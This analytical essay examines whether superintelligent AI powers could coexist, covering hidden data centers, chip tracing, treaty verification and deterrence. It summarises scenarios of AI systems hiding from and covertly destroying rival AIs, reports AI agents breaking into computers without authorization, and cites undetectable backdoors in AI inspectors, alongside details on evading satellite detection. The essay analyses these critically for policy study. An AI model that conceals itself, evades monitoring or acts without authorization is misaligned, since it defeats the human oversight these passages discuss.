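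Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. At the time of the announcement, more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it, but here finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. Until developers clear the backlog, better searching may help attackers more than the model implies.

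A head start lasts only until someone else has a comparable model. Open-weight models have trailed the leading ones by about three months on average, although the lag in hacking ability could differ. If users patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, an eighth of the original number are still vulnerable after three months. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

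Still, these cases are mildly encouraging about how people with a temporary lead might behave. Anthropic briefly had what may have been the best hacking tool in the world, and used it to help other companies, including competitors such as Google, improve their defenses. All Windows and Linux users, including those in China, can benefit from the repairs. A leader in some other technology might similarly give away defenses while keeping the weapon to itself.

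But the companies had little reason to attack. They would have faced prosecution and lost their customers, and no hacking campaign would have let them rule anyone. They also knew competitors were close behind, so the advantage wouldn't have lasted. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of how a government would act if it believed it could permanently disarm its enemies. Restricting access also protects people only if the owner stays in control, and in 2026 AI agents broke into several organizations' computers without anyone authorizing them to.

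Governments have sometimes kept software flaws secret so they could exploit them. The US National Security Agency reportedly knew about the flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years and used it for spying instead of telling Microsoft. It warned the company only after someone had stolen its hacking tools. A government that secretly had a superintelligent system would have to decide whether to disclose each flaw the system found, and its rivals would probably have to assume that it was keeping the most useful ones secret.

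## Could anyone survive, or prepare an attack, by hiding?

A government can keep a software flaw secret for years because it is only information. A data center or a weapons factory is harder to hide, since it takes up space, uses power and employs people. Herd's scenario depends on an attacker building factories that rivals can't find, while people with no superintelligent system of their own try to avoid notice.

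### Three reasons to hide

Someone might hide to survive a war, like a family in a bunker; to keep a force that can retaliate, like the crew of a missile submarine; or to prepare an attack, like Herd's attacker.

Hidden shelters and hidden retaliatory forces can make a rivalry calmer. An attacker who wants to remove every possible future opponent has less to gain if many of them will survive in shelters. A country whose retaliatory force would survive an attack can wait in a crisis instead of rushing to use it. A secret project to build a decisive weapon makes a rivalry more tense, because rivals who suspect one have reason to strike before it succeeds. Since they don't know where it is, they may attack the power grid, the chip factories or the government behind it.

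Outsiders may be unable to tell whether someone is hiding to survive an attack or to prepare one. An underground data center that keeps a backup of a country's AI could also train a new one. During the Cold War, critics of civil defense warned that a government that could shelter its people might be more willing to start a nuclear war. Switzerland has enough shelter places for its whole population, but this doesn't alarm other countries because it has no nuclear weapons. A shelter that protected the owner of a superintelligent AI and the AI's backups would be more alarming, because the owner would have less to fear from retaliation.

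The equipment needed also varies greatly with the aim of hiding. A finished AI model is a file that fits on a few hard drives, and a few racks of servers can run several copies of it. Training a better model takes tens of thousands of chips, and building an army takes factories, so the most threatening activities are also the hardest to hide.

### What gives a large AI project away

Electricity use is the most obvious sign of a large data center. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. The same paper cites an estimate that only about 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so searchers would have a fairly short list to check.

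*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center must be to escape detection. A 10-megawatt data center, enough for about 10,000 H100s, fits in a modest building but needs cooling equipment normally used for much larger ones. Joshua Clymer wrote software to recognize data centers in satellite images. In its test sample, it found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

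| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | How easily searchers could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts or more | Easily, unless the owner goes to great lengths to conceal it |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Usually, mainly from satellite images |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | With difficulty, because many commercial buildings look similar |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Hardly at all from outside |

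These limits are uncertain in both directions. The 10-megawatt figure comes only from Clymer's work, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest such site would have about 6 percent of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Public lists of data centers are a poor guide to what exists. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) includes more than 500 machines but probably covers only 10 to 20 percent of all AI supercomputers, so a site missing from a list may be obscure rather than deliberately hidden. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that such lists also vary in accuracy and that satellite images provide an independent check on them. *Verifying International Agreements on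 AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite images with infrared images, records from suppliers of specialized parts, and inspections of suspicious buildings.

Chips can also be traced, because so few companies can make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's work tracing 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million. At most, one secret owner could have all of those, which would give it nearly as much computing power as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. That is very unlikely, since small companies and universities presumably own many of the missing chips.

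Smuggling shows that chips can't always be traced. Epoch AI estimates that, despite American export controls, smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about 3 percent of the world's stock. These chips aren't necessarily in secret military projects, because a Chinese company might smuggle chips just to run a commercial service.

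People may be the weakest point in keeping a project hidden. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a hostile intelligence service could recruit staff at every level of a project while specialists study the building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people and stayed secret from the American public, but at least two of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The secrecy itself was also a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him that they were probably working on a bomb.

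A closed society can hide things much better. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected a program existed, but they didn't learn how large it was until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. Biopreparat's institutes could pass for civilian drug research. The owner of a 100-megawatt data center couldn't disguise it as a laboratory, but could lie about what its chips are doing.

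*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers an undersea site technically feasible but finds that large training runs need far more hands-on maintenance than anyone can easily do underwater. For example, while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. The paper also finds that several kinds of detection together work better than any one alone.

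### The price of staying small

A project can lower its risk of discovery by using fewer chips, but then it falls behind. Suppose a hidden site starts with 1 percent of the leader's compute and never adds more. Better algorithms let it do more with the same chips each year, so it eventually matches what the leader could do at the start. If algorithms improve by a factor of *g* every year, this takes ln(100) ÷ ln(*g*) years.

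| Hidden site's share of the leader's compute | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | Algorithms improve 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 1% | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.1% | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

If the leader quadruples its compute every year, as developers have recently done for their largest training runs, and uses the same improved algorithms, its advantage grows from 100-fold to more than 30,000-fold in those 4.2 years. The calculation is also optimistic for the hidden project because it assumes the project gets every new algorithm immediately. A group that had to make its own discoveries would have far fewer chips for experiments than the leader, and a group that stole the algorithms would need spies, who might be caught.

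A secret AI project gains a much larger advantage if everyone else stops. This is the main worry about any agreement to slow AI down, including the one proposed in *AI 2040*, which recommends that the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence until about 2040. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2040*, that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

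Both numbers are uncertain. Smugglers alone have probably moved more than 1.5 percent of the world's AI compute into China, although governments that agreed to cooperate could find many of those chips. The ten-year estimate depends on how fast the secret project's algorithms improve. With 1.5 percent of the leader's compute, the project would match the leader's starting point in 3.8 years if its algorithms improved threefold each year, and in about ten years if they improved 1.5-fold. The slower pace is a reasonable assumption for a small, isolated group, but less so if the group can steal research from the large legal projects. Matching the leader's starting point might also fall well short of what an intelligence explosion requires.

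A slow project has to stay secret for longer. If rivals have a 20 percent chance of discovering it each year, it has about a 39 percent chance of staying secret for 4.2 years and an 11 percent chance of staying secret for ten. No one knows the real yearly chance of discovery. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, hid its size for about 15 years, but an Iranian opposition group exposed the uranium plant at Natanz in 2002, before it was working.

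Hiding also gets easier over time as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 10,000 in a little over two years and 1,000 in a little over four. A cluster of 1,000 chips is well below the size that satellites reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of an agreement, such as monitoring known chips or tracking new ones. The leader's better systems might still defeat anything built this way, but only if the leader has kept improving them.

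### Proving that nothing is there

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side needed a way to settle doubtful cases. Daley (2026) points out in the War on the Rocks essay *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

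Daley applies this to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs in advance. Closer inspection would give each government more confidence but also reveal secrets its rival could use in a war. Limiting inspection to protect those secrets would leave more doubt. Better AI analysis would find more violations in the same records, but also more secrets. Domestic opponents could use any remaining doubt to demand further access. Daley's central claim is that solving one of these problems can make another worse.

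He also concedes that a country that expects a lasting victory has no reason to warn its rival. His agreement works best when neither side is sure that a lead would last. The harder technical problem is that records from known data centers can't show that no others exist. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), governments could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, but some doubt about hidden sites would remain.

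A government's suspicion that its rival has a secret project shrinks slowly, even when searches find nothing. Suppose the government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that such a project exists, and that a search would find it four times out of five. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. A second, independent search that also found nothing would lower it to about 0.4 percent, but one with the same blind spots as the first would not lower it at all. Even 0.4 percent might be too high a risk for a government that expects a secret project to mean permanent defeat.

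A state that hints at hidden weapons to deter one enemy can provoke another, even if it has no such weapons. Between November 2002 and March 2003, UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later confirmed that there were none. They also concluded that Saddam Hussein had kept his capabilities ambiguous partly to deter Iran.

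### Secrets in plain sight

A company with a well-known data center can hide its progress just by keeping quiet about what its newest system can do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, predicts in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that the first company with AGI will, by default, keep it secret for months while using it to build something better.

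He argues against this for two reasons. First, only a few dozen people would be able to judge whether the system was safe, and outside experts who might have noticed a mistake would never get to examine it. Second, an equally small group of executives and officials would decide how to use it, which could let them take power before anyone else knew this was possible. This second danger is the same as in Herd's scenario, except that the hidden project is inside a familiar company.

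Secrecy can protect a leader against theft, and an announcement might provoke a sabotage attempt. OpenAI's experience with o1 also suggests that revealing even a little helps competitors catch up. Kokotajlo's proposals address some of these concerns because they don't require companies to publish their algorithms. In a 2024 article with the policy analyst Dean Ball, he asked companies to protect whistleblowers and to disclose their systems' capabilities, the goals they train the systems to follow, and their reasons for thinking the systems are safe. But a frightened rival would learn from these disclosures how little time it had left, so openness reduces the risk of a secret takeover more clearly than the risk of an early attack.

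### What hiding costs people

Whole countries can't hide, because their cities, farms and ports are visible from space and their rivals already have maps of them. Only small groups could hide, and they would have to give up most of the goods and services other people provide.

Food alone would be a serious problem for people in hiding. An adult needs about 260 kilograms of dry grain a year, so 1,000 people would need 2,600 tonnes to last ten years. Growing food underground instead would take a lot of power. People eat about 2,500 kilocalories a day, or a steady 120 watts. If indoor farming turned 1 percent of its electricity into food, roughly the efficiency that lamps and crops can reach, each person would need 12 kilowatts. A hidden town of 1,000 would need 12 megawatts for farming, which is more than the power used by the data center that satellites can reliably find.

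Sealed refuges can fail in other ways. In 1991, eight people moved into Biosphere 2, an airtight complex of greenhouses in Arizona, for two years. They lost a lot of weight, and oxygen fell from 21 to about 14 percent of the air before the managers pumped more in from outside. People in hiding would also need medicine, spare parts and enough skilled workers to replace those who died.

Survivors in hiding would also need news, but radio transmissions might reveal them. The Japanese officer Hiroo Onoda hid in the Philippine jungle until 1974, nearly three decades after Japan surrendered, because he dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the war as a trick. People hiding from a superintelligent enemy would have much better reason to distrust a message that it was safe to come out.

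In a 2015 paper on refuges, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that purpose-built shelters would help humanity recover from only a few kinds of disaster, partly because submarines, government bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some protection. He was considering disasters in which nobody hunts for survivors. If an enemy were searching, people might be able to stay hidden for a few months, but a community that wants to raise children and last for generations can't depend on never being found.

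Small groups can survive without hiding if stronger ones leave them alone. The people of North Sentinel Island live in a well-known location, but they have kept their way of life because they resist outsiders and India's government bans visits. In a world of superintelligent powers, most people's survival would depend much more on similar restraint by those powers than on good bunkers.

### Underground and off Earth

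Rock protects a bunker from bombs but makes it harder to cool. Heat spreads only about 5 or 6 meters through solid rock in a year, so a busy data center has to send its heat to the surface in air or water. Digging also takes years and produces visible piles of rubble. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant under a mountain, but Western intelligence agencies had found it by the time Iran declared it in September 2009. A bunker for a dozen people or a few servers is far easier to keep secret than a growing factory.

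Space offers more room, but getting there is hard to hide. American infrared satellites detect rocket launches around the world, and radars and telescopes track tens of thousands of objects in orbit. The servers for 10,000 H100s weigh about 160 tonnes without solar panels or radiators. Today's most common large rocket would need about ten launches to carry them even to low orbit.

Waste heat is a problem there too, because a spacecraft can shed it only by radiating it. A site that used 130 megawatts would need about 150,000 square meters of radiator at room temperature, or some 20 soccer fields, glowing in the infrared against a very cold sky. A small, inactive object is much harder to spot. Astronomers have found fewer than half of the near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 meters, so a dormant backup might go unnoticed for a long time if nobody saw it leave. It couldn't do much until it was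 running and producing heat.

A settlement would also depend on supplies for years. The Moon is three days away, but a trip to Mars takes about seven months, and good launch dates for Mars come only once every 26 months. A rival could see a supply ship coming and stop the next one from leaving. Machines that made everything they needed from local rock would remove this weakness, but nobody has built them.

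Even if such machines existed, growth would take time. Binder estimates that automated industry on Earth would double every year. At that rate, a 1-megawatt factory would need ten years to reach 1,000 megawatts and about 22 to match the world's current electricity use. An industrial explosion on Earth would start from a far larger base, so Herd's attacker needs machines that double much faster than this, or rivals who aren't growing at all.

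The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that moving into space would make humanity less safe. In his view, the most important space technology so far is the ballistic missile, which crosses space on its way to a city and gives its victims only minutes to react. He expects colonies on other worlds to grow apart from Earth and to fight it, possibly with asteroids. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a system able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settlements would be too far apart for any government to police, so each would have reason to fear a first strike.

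In 2013, an asteroid of about 12,000 tonnes exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with roughly the energy of 30 Hiroshima bombs. Nobody saw it coming, because it approached from the direction of the Sun. It injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass, and killed none. An attacker would need a much bigger asteroid and a way to steer it for months or years without anyone noticing. Distance also slows attacks and leaves less to fight over, and Deudney and Torres probably underrate both effects. But their arguments are strong reasons to doubt that a refuge in space would reassure anyone on Earth, since a colony that could survive a war could also start one.

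### The dark forest

The best-known argument that hiding is the only safe policy comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. It offers an answer to a question the physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950. If the universe has so many planets, why has nobody heard from anyone? Liu's characters conclude that every civilization keeps quiet because any that reveals itself gets destroyed. The argument has four premises:

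1. Every civilization wants above all to survive.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe is fixed.
3. No civilization can be sure of another's intentions, or of what the other believes about its own. Liu calls this a chain of suspicion.
4. A weak civilization may suddenly overtake a strong one, because technology can advance explosively.

These seem to imply that even a harmless-looking neighbor is a threat, and that the safest response is to destroy it at once. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, presents this as two games. In the first, Earth decides whether to broadcast its position. If it stays silent, both sides get 0. If it broadcasts, both still get 0 if an alien civilization ignores the message or replies. But if the aliens destroy Earth, Earth loses 1 and they gain something by removing a future threat. The aliens therefore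 attack if Earth broadcasts, so Earth should stay silent. In the second game, aliens who hold back give Earth a chance to attack them, so they attack first.

The result depends on the payoffs chosen. In these games, peaceful contact is worth nothing, and an attack always works at no loss to the attacker. If removing a threat is worth 0.1 and peaceful contact is worth 0.2 to each side, both do better by talking. Naudé notes that an attack might also reveal the attacker's position to someone else, which is another reason for restraint. If being destroyed has a payoff of −1 and removing the threat has a payoff of 0.1, attacking is worse than staying silent once the chance that it exposes the attacker to a fatal strike exceeds about 9 percent.

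Unlike distant alien civilizations, rivals on Earth already know about each other, so it's too late to hide by staying silent. They can also talk. An exchange of messages with the nearest star would take more than eight years, but Washington can reach Beijing in seconds. American and Chinese companies trade, hire each other's graduates and read each other's papers. Spies and satellites provide further evidence about intentions. Suspicion remains, because a government's good intentions today don't guarantee how it will use its strength later. The fourth premise is also at least as plausible for AI as for aliens. But those premises alone lead back to Fearon's commitment problem, in which rivals might still find a bargain, not to a rule of shooting on sight.

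Even in Liu's novel, two civilizations that know about each other can reach a truce. Earth holds off an invasion by threatening to broadcast the invaders' position along with its own, which would get both destroyed. The argument fits the owners of superintelligence best if one of them starts a project that nobody else knows about, or if AI systems escape and spread without any owner.

### Would AI systems hide from each other?

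In *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on his blog Continuations, the technology investor Albert Wenger draws an optimistic conclusion from the dark forest. He considers a world with many artificial superintelligences, some of which don't share human goals. Each might realize that the others would attack it if it became too conspicuous, so it would avoid accumulating too many resources and get on with whatever it wanted to do. Wenger thinks this could be fairly stable, much as mutual assured destruction has kept nuclear powers from fighting, and he counts it as a reason to want many such systems instead of one.

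Wenger's balance depends on systems noticing when one of them grows too large and being strong enough to stop it. If they are all small and hidden, it is unclear how they could do either. The first one to grow unnoticed would gain the advantage the others fear. Wenger may be right that a conspicuous bid for power would unite the others against it, but this works better when rivals can watch each other.

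*The Silent War*, an essay by A. Nobody on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that hidden systems will destroy each other. In its scenario, the attacker first maps its rival's processors, backups and methods of copying itself. It waits until it can reach them all, then wipes everything out in a single attack, perhaps within seconds. The researchers working for the rival's owner see only that a leading AI system has failed for no apparent reason. If some copies survive, the winner keeps gathering resources while the loser uses most of its intelligence to stay hidden. The essay argues that cooperation can't last, because a single system built to hunt the others would force all of them to strike first.

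A. Nobody raises some objections, including that a sensible AI would have scattered backups and that people might notice a pattern of failures, and answers that a superintelligent attacker would have planned for both. But the plan requires both perfect concealment and a perfect attack, and these conflict. To learn where every backup is, the attacker has to break into its rival's systems or spy on the rival's staff, and each attempt might alert the rival. If it has a 5 percent chance of being noticed at each of ten sites, it has about a 40 percent chance of being noticed at least once. With fifty sites, the chance is about 92 percent. If it guesses where the backups are instead, it can't be sure that its attack will reach them all.

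Disconnected backups make this worse, because the attacker has to send someone or something to destroy them. A fire or a drone strike at a storage site is easy to see, even if nobody can tell who ordered it, and several on the same day would hardly look like a technical failure. The attacker could stagger the attacks, but then the rival would have time to make new copies.

Waiting to perfect an attack is also risky. A weaker system that expects to be attacked could strike first, even clumsily, and force the stronger system to abandon its preparations and defend itself. That may lead to more fighting than the essay predicts, but the fighting would be visible, so people and other systems could respond. They could share warnings and defend themselves together, as states have often done against an aggressive neighbor, rather than attack each other.

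The essay's prediction is also hard to test. The essay suggests watching for advanced AI projects that fail irreversibly without an obvious cause, but software projects often fail for obscure reasons, so a few such failures would be weak evidence of a secret war. Traces of deliberate tampering would be much stronger evidence, but according to the essay, a competent attacker would have removed them.

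## Could several superintelligent powers coexist?

Even if nobody hides, peace gets harder to keep as the number of owners grows. Suppose each owner of a superintelligent AI independently has a 0.1 percent chance each year of launching a ruinous attack. The chance of avoiding such an attack for 50 years would be 86 percent with three owners and less than 1 percent with a hundred.

| Owners | Chance of no attack in 50 years | Chance of no attack in 200 years |
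|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 61% | 14% |
| 30 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

This fits Herd's view, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, that a handful of governments could probably coexist for a while but not indefinitely. Any constant risk of attack, however small, eventually leads to one, so a lasting peace needs the risk to keep falling. If each owner's annual risk started at 0.1 percent and shrank by 5 percent a year, three owners would have about a 94 percent chance of never seeing an attack, while a hundred would have about a 14 percent chance.

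The owners' risks of attacking probably wouldn't be independent, because a crisis could lead several of them to attack at once. If each owner's average risk stays the same, clustering the attacks into fewer years leaves more years peaceful. In the extreme case, where all the owners attack in the same year or none do, a hundred owners would have the same 95 percent chance of 50 peaceful years as a single owner. But each owner in a large group has more rivals to fear, which could raise every owner's risk of attacking.

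Nuclear history gives a rough idea of the risk. The nine nuclear-armed countries have had their weapons for roughly 500 years combined, and none has used one since 1945. If each had a 1 percent chance of using them in any year, the chance of such a record would be under 1 percent. At 0.1 percent, it would be about 61 percent. So 1 percent looks too high, but the record is consistent with both 0.1 percent and zero. Most of those countries also had reason to fear retaliation, and a superintelligent attacker might not.

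### The attacker's dilemma

Owners can lower the risk by making attacks less rewarding. One argument, which Herd answered in May 2026, is that attacking is a bad choice if others will probably detect the attack, can punish it severely, and can deny the attacker its gains. Security specialists call this an attacker's dilemma.

A complicated attack gives defenders many chances to notice it, and one that needs many people can fail because one of them talks. This weakens the familiar complaint that defenders have to succeed every time, while attackers need to succeed only once. The Irish Republican Army made that complaint's point in 1984, after its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher.

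In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell studied covert adversaries, attackers who are willing to cheat but don't want to get caught. In their model, each attempt to cheat has at least a probability ε of being detected by the others, and ε is called the deterrence factor.

Suppose an undetected attack gains *G*, while a detected one gains nothing and brings a punishment that costs *L*. If the chance of detection is exactly ε, attacking is worthwhile only when

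(1 − ε)*G* > ε*L*

So ε has to be above *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*) to deter the attack. If the gain is 10 and the punishment is a loss of 100, a detection chance of just over 9 percent is enough. If the gain is also 100, the chance has to be above 50 percent. Both thresholds depend on denying a caught attacker its gains. If the attacker could keep the 100 even when caught, only certain detection would cancel out the benefit of attacking.

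If an attack disarms everyone before they detect it, *L* is zero, so rivals have to notice the preparations while they can still stop them. The argument also assumes that attackers calculate, but an owner who acts out of spite or badly misjudges the odds might attack anyway.

### Leaving the monitored area

Herd replied that a superintelligent system could move assets underground or into space, where rivals couldn't watch them. This lowers ε in the formula, because rivals are less likely to see the attack coming, and lowers *L*, because the attacker's backups might survive any punishment. He made an exception for AI systems near the human level, which might agree that superintelligence would endanger all their owners and help them enforce a ban on building it.

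Moving enough equipment to matter would be hard to hide at first, since rivals can detect rocket launches and large excavations. The powers could agree to inspect everything that leaves the monitored area. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* extends this idea to superintelligent surveillance of probes spreading through the galaxy. One risk it discusses is a free-for-all in which people race to claim resources and waste many of them on making their probes faster.

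A monitor on every spacecraft would extend the monitored area as people expanded into space. That could answer Herd's objection, but only if the owners trusted the monitors and agreed to them before anyone launched a craft without one.

### Agreements that AI could help enforce

Superintelligent advisers might solve Fearon's commitment problem. In the earlier example, Weakville couldn't credibly promise that it would still accept a small share of the prize after it had a better AI system. If both countries had inspected that system and knew that it would refuse to attack Strongland, Strongland could believe the promise.

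In his 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz considered a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. If one player submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, the other does best by submitting the same program, so both cooperate even though they play only once. Owners of superintelligent systems could similarly hand a few important decisions, such as when to launch interceptors, to programs that both sides have read.

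AI could also make inspections less intrusive. An AI inspector could examine everything in a rival's data center, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then be erased. This would ease the conflict Daley described between giving inspectors enough access and protecting military secrets. The two countries could also build one AI system together to enforce the agreement.

Somebody would still have to give up power first. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before it accepted the controls, and the two countries never agreed. A clever adviser might divide such a bargain into many small steps, so that neither side risked much at any step. This would work less well if one side's AI improved greatly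 between steps.

### Who would verify the verifier?

A country would have good reason to distrust an AI inspector built by its rival. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, if standard assumptions in cryptography are correct, someone who trains a machine-learning model can give it a backdoor that no practical amount of outside testing would reveal. An AI inspector might therefore pass every test and still give a false report when its builder sent a secret signal.

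If a second AI checks the inspector, the countries must also decide whether to trust the second AI. Each country could use its own system, but the weaker system might miss something the stronger one had hidden. The country that is behind, which most needs reassurance, would therefore be the least able to check.

American, Russian and international experts faced a similar problem between 1996 and 2002, when they designed equipment to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons. The equipment hid the detailed measurements and showed only a red or green light. The country that owned the plutonium had to be sure that the equipment wouldn't leak secrets, while the inspectors had to be sure that the owner hadn't rigged it. The experts built working prototypes, but the governments never used them for real inspections.

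Rival powers might be able to use mathematical proofs to verify claims about each other's AI systems. A short, simple program can check a proof even if finding it took extraordinary ability. A superintelligent system could prove something about its own code, and people on both sides could check the proof with programs they had written years earlier. They would also need to trust the chips running the code, perhaps by taking apart a random sample.

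Proofs about how an AI system will behave would work best for narrow promises, such as that an interceptor can't fire outside a certain area. Nobody knows how to state "this system will never help conquer another country" precisely enough to prove it. A proof about one system also can't rule out another system in a hidden data center.

### Could retaliation protect the weak?

Agreements among the owners of superintelligent AI wouldn't necessarily protect people who own none. Some people who expect future weapons to favor attack think the weak could be safe anyway. An automated economy might be so productive that the owners could keep everyone comfortable for only a tiny share of their wealth, and at least a few would probably want to. If another owner tried to get rid of everyone else, these more generous owners could threaten to retaliate with weapons that nobody can stop.

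The threat of retaliation wouldn't have to be very reliable, because the attacker would have little to gain. Suppose that taking everything the weak have would make the attacker 1 percent richer, and that retaliation would destroy half of its wealth. The attacker would lose wealth on average if the chance of retaliation were above 2 percent. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it in a similar way.

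This argument is partly right, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who can destroy the generous owners' weapons first. Those owners might also be unwilling to start a devastating war for people who were already dead. They could make the threat more believable by having an AI system retaliate automatically, but then a false alarm could cause the war. Giving the weak their own such weapons would make them less dependent on other people's generosity, but it would also increase the number of owners from a few to hundreds, any of whom might attack.

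### How a leader could show restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. This reassurance is meant to protect the United States from a preventive war, though they don't claim it is the best way to avoid one.

A country that would suffer for breaking a promise today may be able to break it with little harm to itself once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Its intentions may also change, because new people come to power or because great power changes the people who have it.

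Spending a lot of money to show good faith doesn't help much. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to a peaceful leader and 100 to an aggressive one, who also expects to gain 80 by attacking rivals later. The aggressive leader would pay any amount the peaceful one would, so the payment doesn't show which kind of leader made it. A deposit that leaders lose only if they attack would work better. In this example, a deposit of more than 80 would make attacking unprofitable.

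Patell and Guest doubt that any of the measures available now would fully reassure rivals who were certain that the United States would soon be able to trample them and would want to. But real rivals would be uncertain. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone such power, a 50 percent chance that the United States will get it, and a 40 percent chance that it would then trample the rival. The overall risk is then 10 percent. Lowering only the last figure to 20 percent would halve that risk, which might be enough to prevent a war. The reassurance also doesn't have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

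Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures that the United States could begin soon, since each is weak by itself.

| Measure | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Regular talks about how the United States would use powerful AI | Promises are cheap, and today's officials can't speak for future ones |
| Writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models are trained to follow | Training doesn't reliably make models follow rules, and someone could retrain them |
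| Chips that prevent AI systems from having certain dangerous capabilities | The technology may be years away, and an AI system that is good at general research could still help develop weapons |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | They might change once they had much more power, or leave |
| More oversight of secret weapons programs | Announcing it could suggest that frightening new weapons are on the way |
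| Giving Congress more say over a first strike | The president might find a legal way around it |

Patell and Guest point out that a 2014 bill on war powers applied only to combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An AI attack might take minutes and involve no soldiers. Presidents can also withhold information about covert operations from most of Congress, potentially indefinitely.

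These measures mostly concern the government, although companies are building the leading systems. Rivals may not see much difference between the two. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Stronger guarantees would need new technology or a much greater sacrifice. For example, the United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest acknowledge that placing enough chips abroad to matter may be politically impossible, and that the United States might take them back by force. But it would have to retake them at the same time as it attacked the rival, which would make the attack harder.

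Rival powers could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression. The engineer Eric Drexler described such "active shields" in 1987. The weapons would have to recognize aggression correctly, and rivals would need proof that nobody could remove the restriction. A shield could still help an aggressor that had other weapons. For example, a missile defense might stop the few missiles that the victim had left after a first strike.

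The most drastic proposal is a mechanism that automatically destroys or locks important American assets if the United States strikes first. It would be a powerful deterrent, but a false alarm or a successful hack could cripple the country. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

### When would a pause be in everyone's interest?

Rivals could stop racing for a lead instead of making promises about one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, uses a game to work out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests. In the game, a leader and a follower each decide once whether to race or pause.

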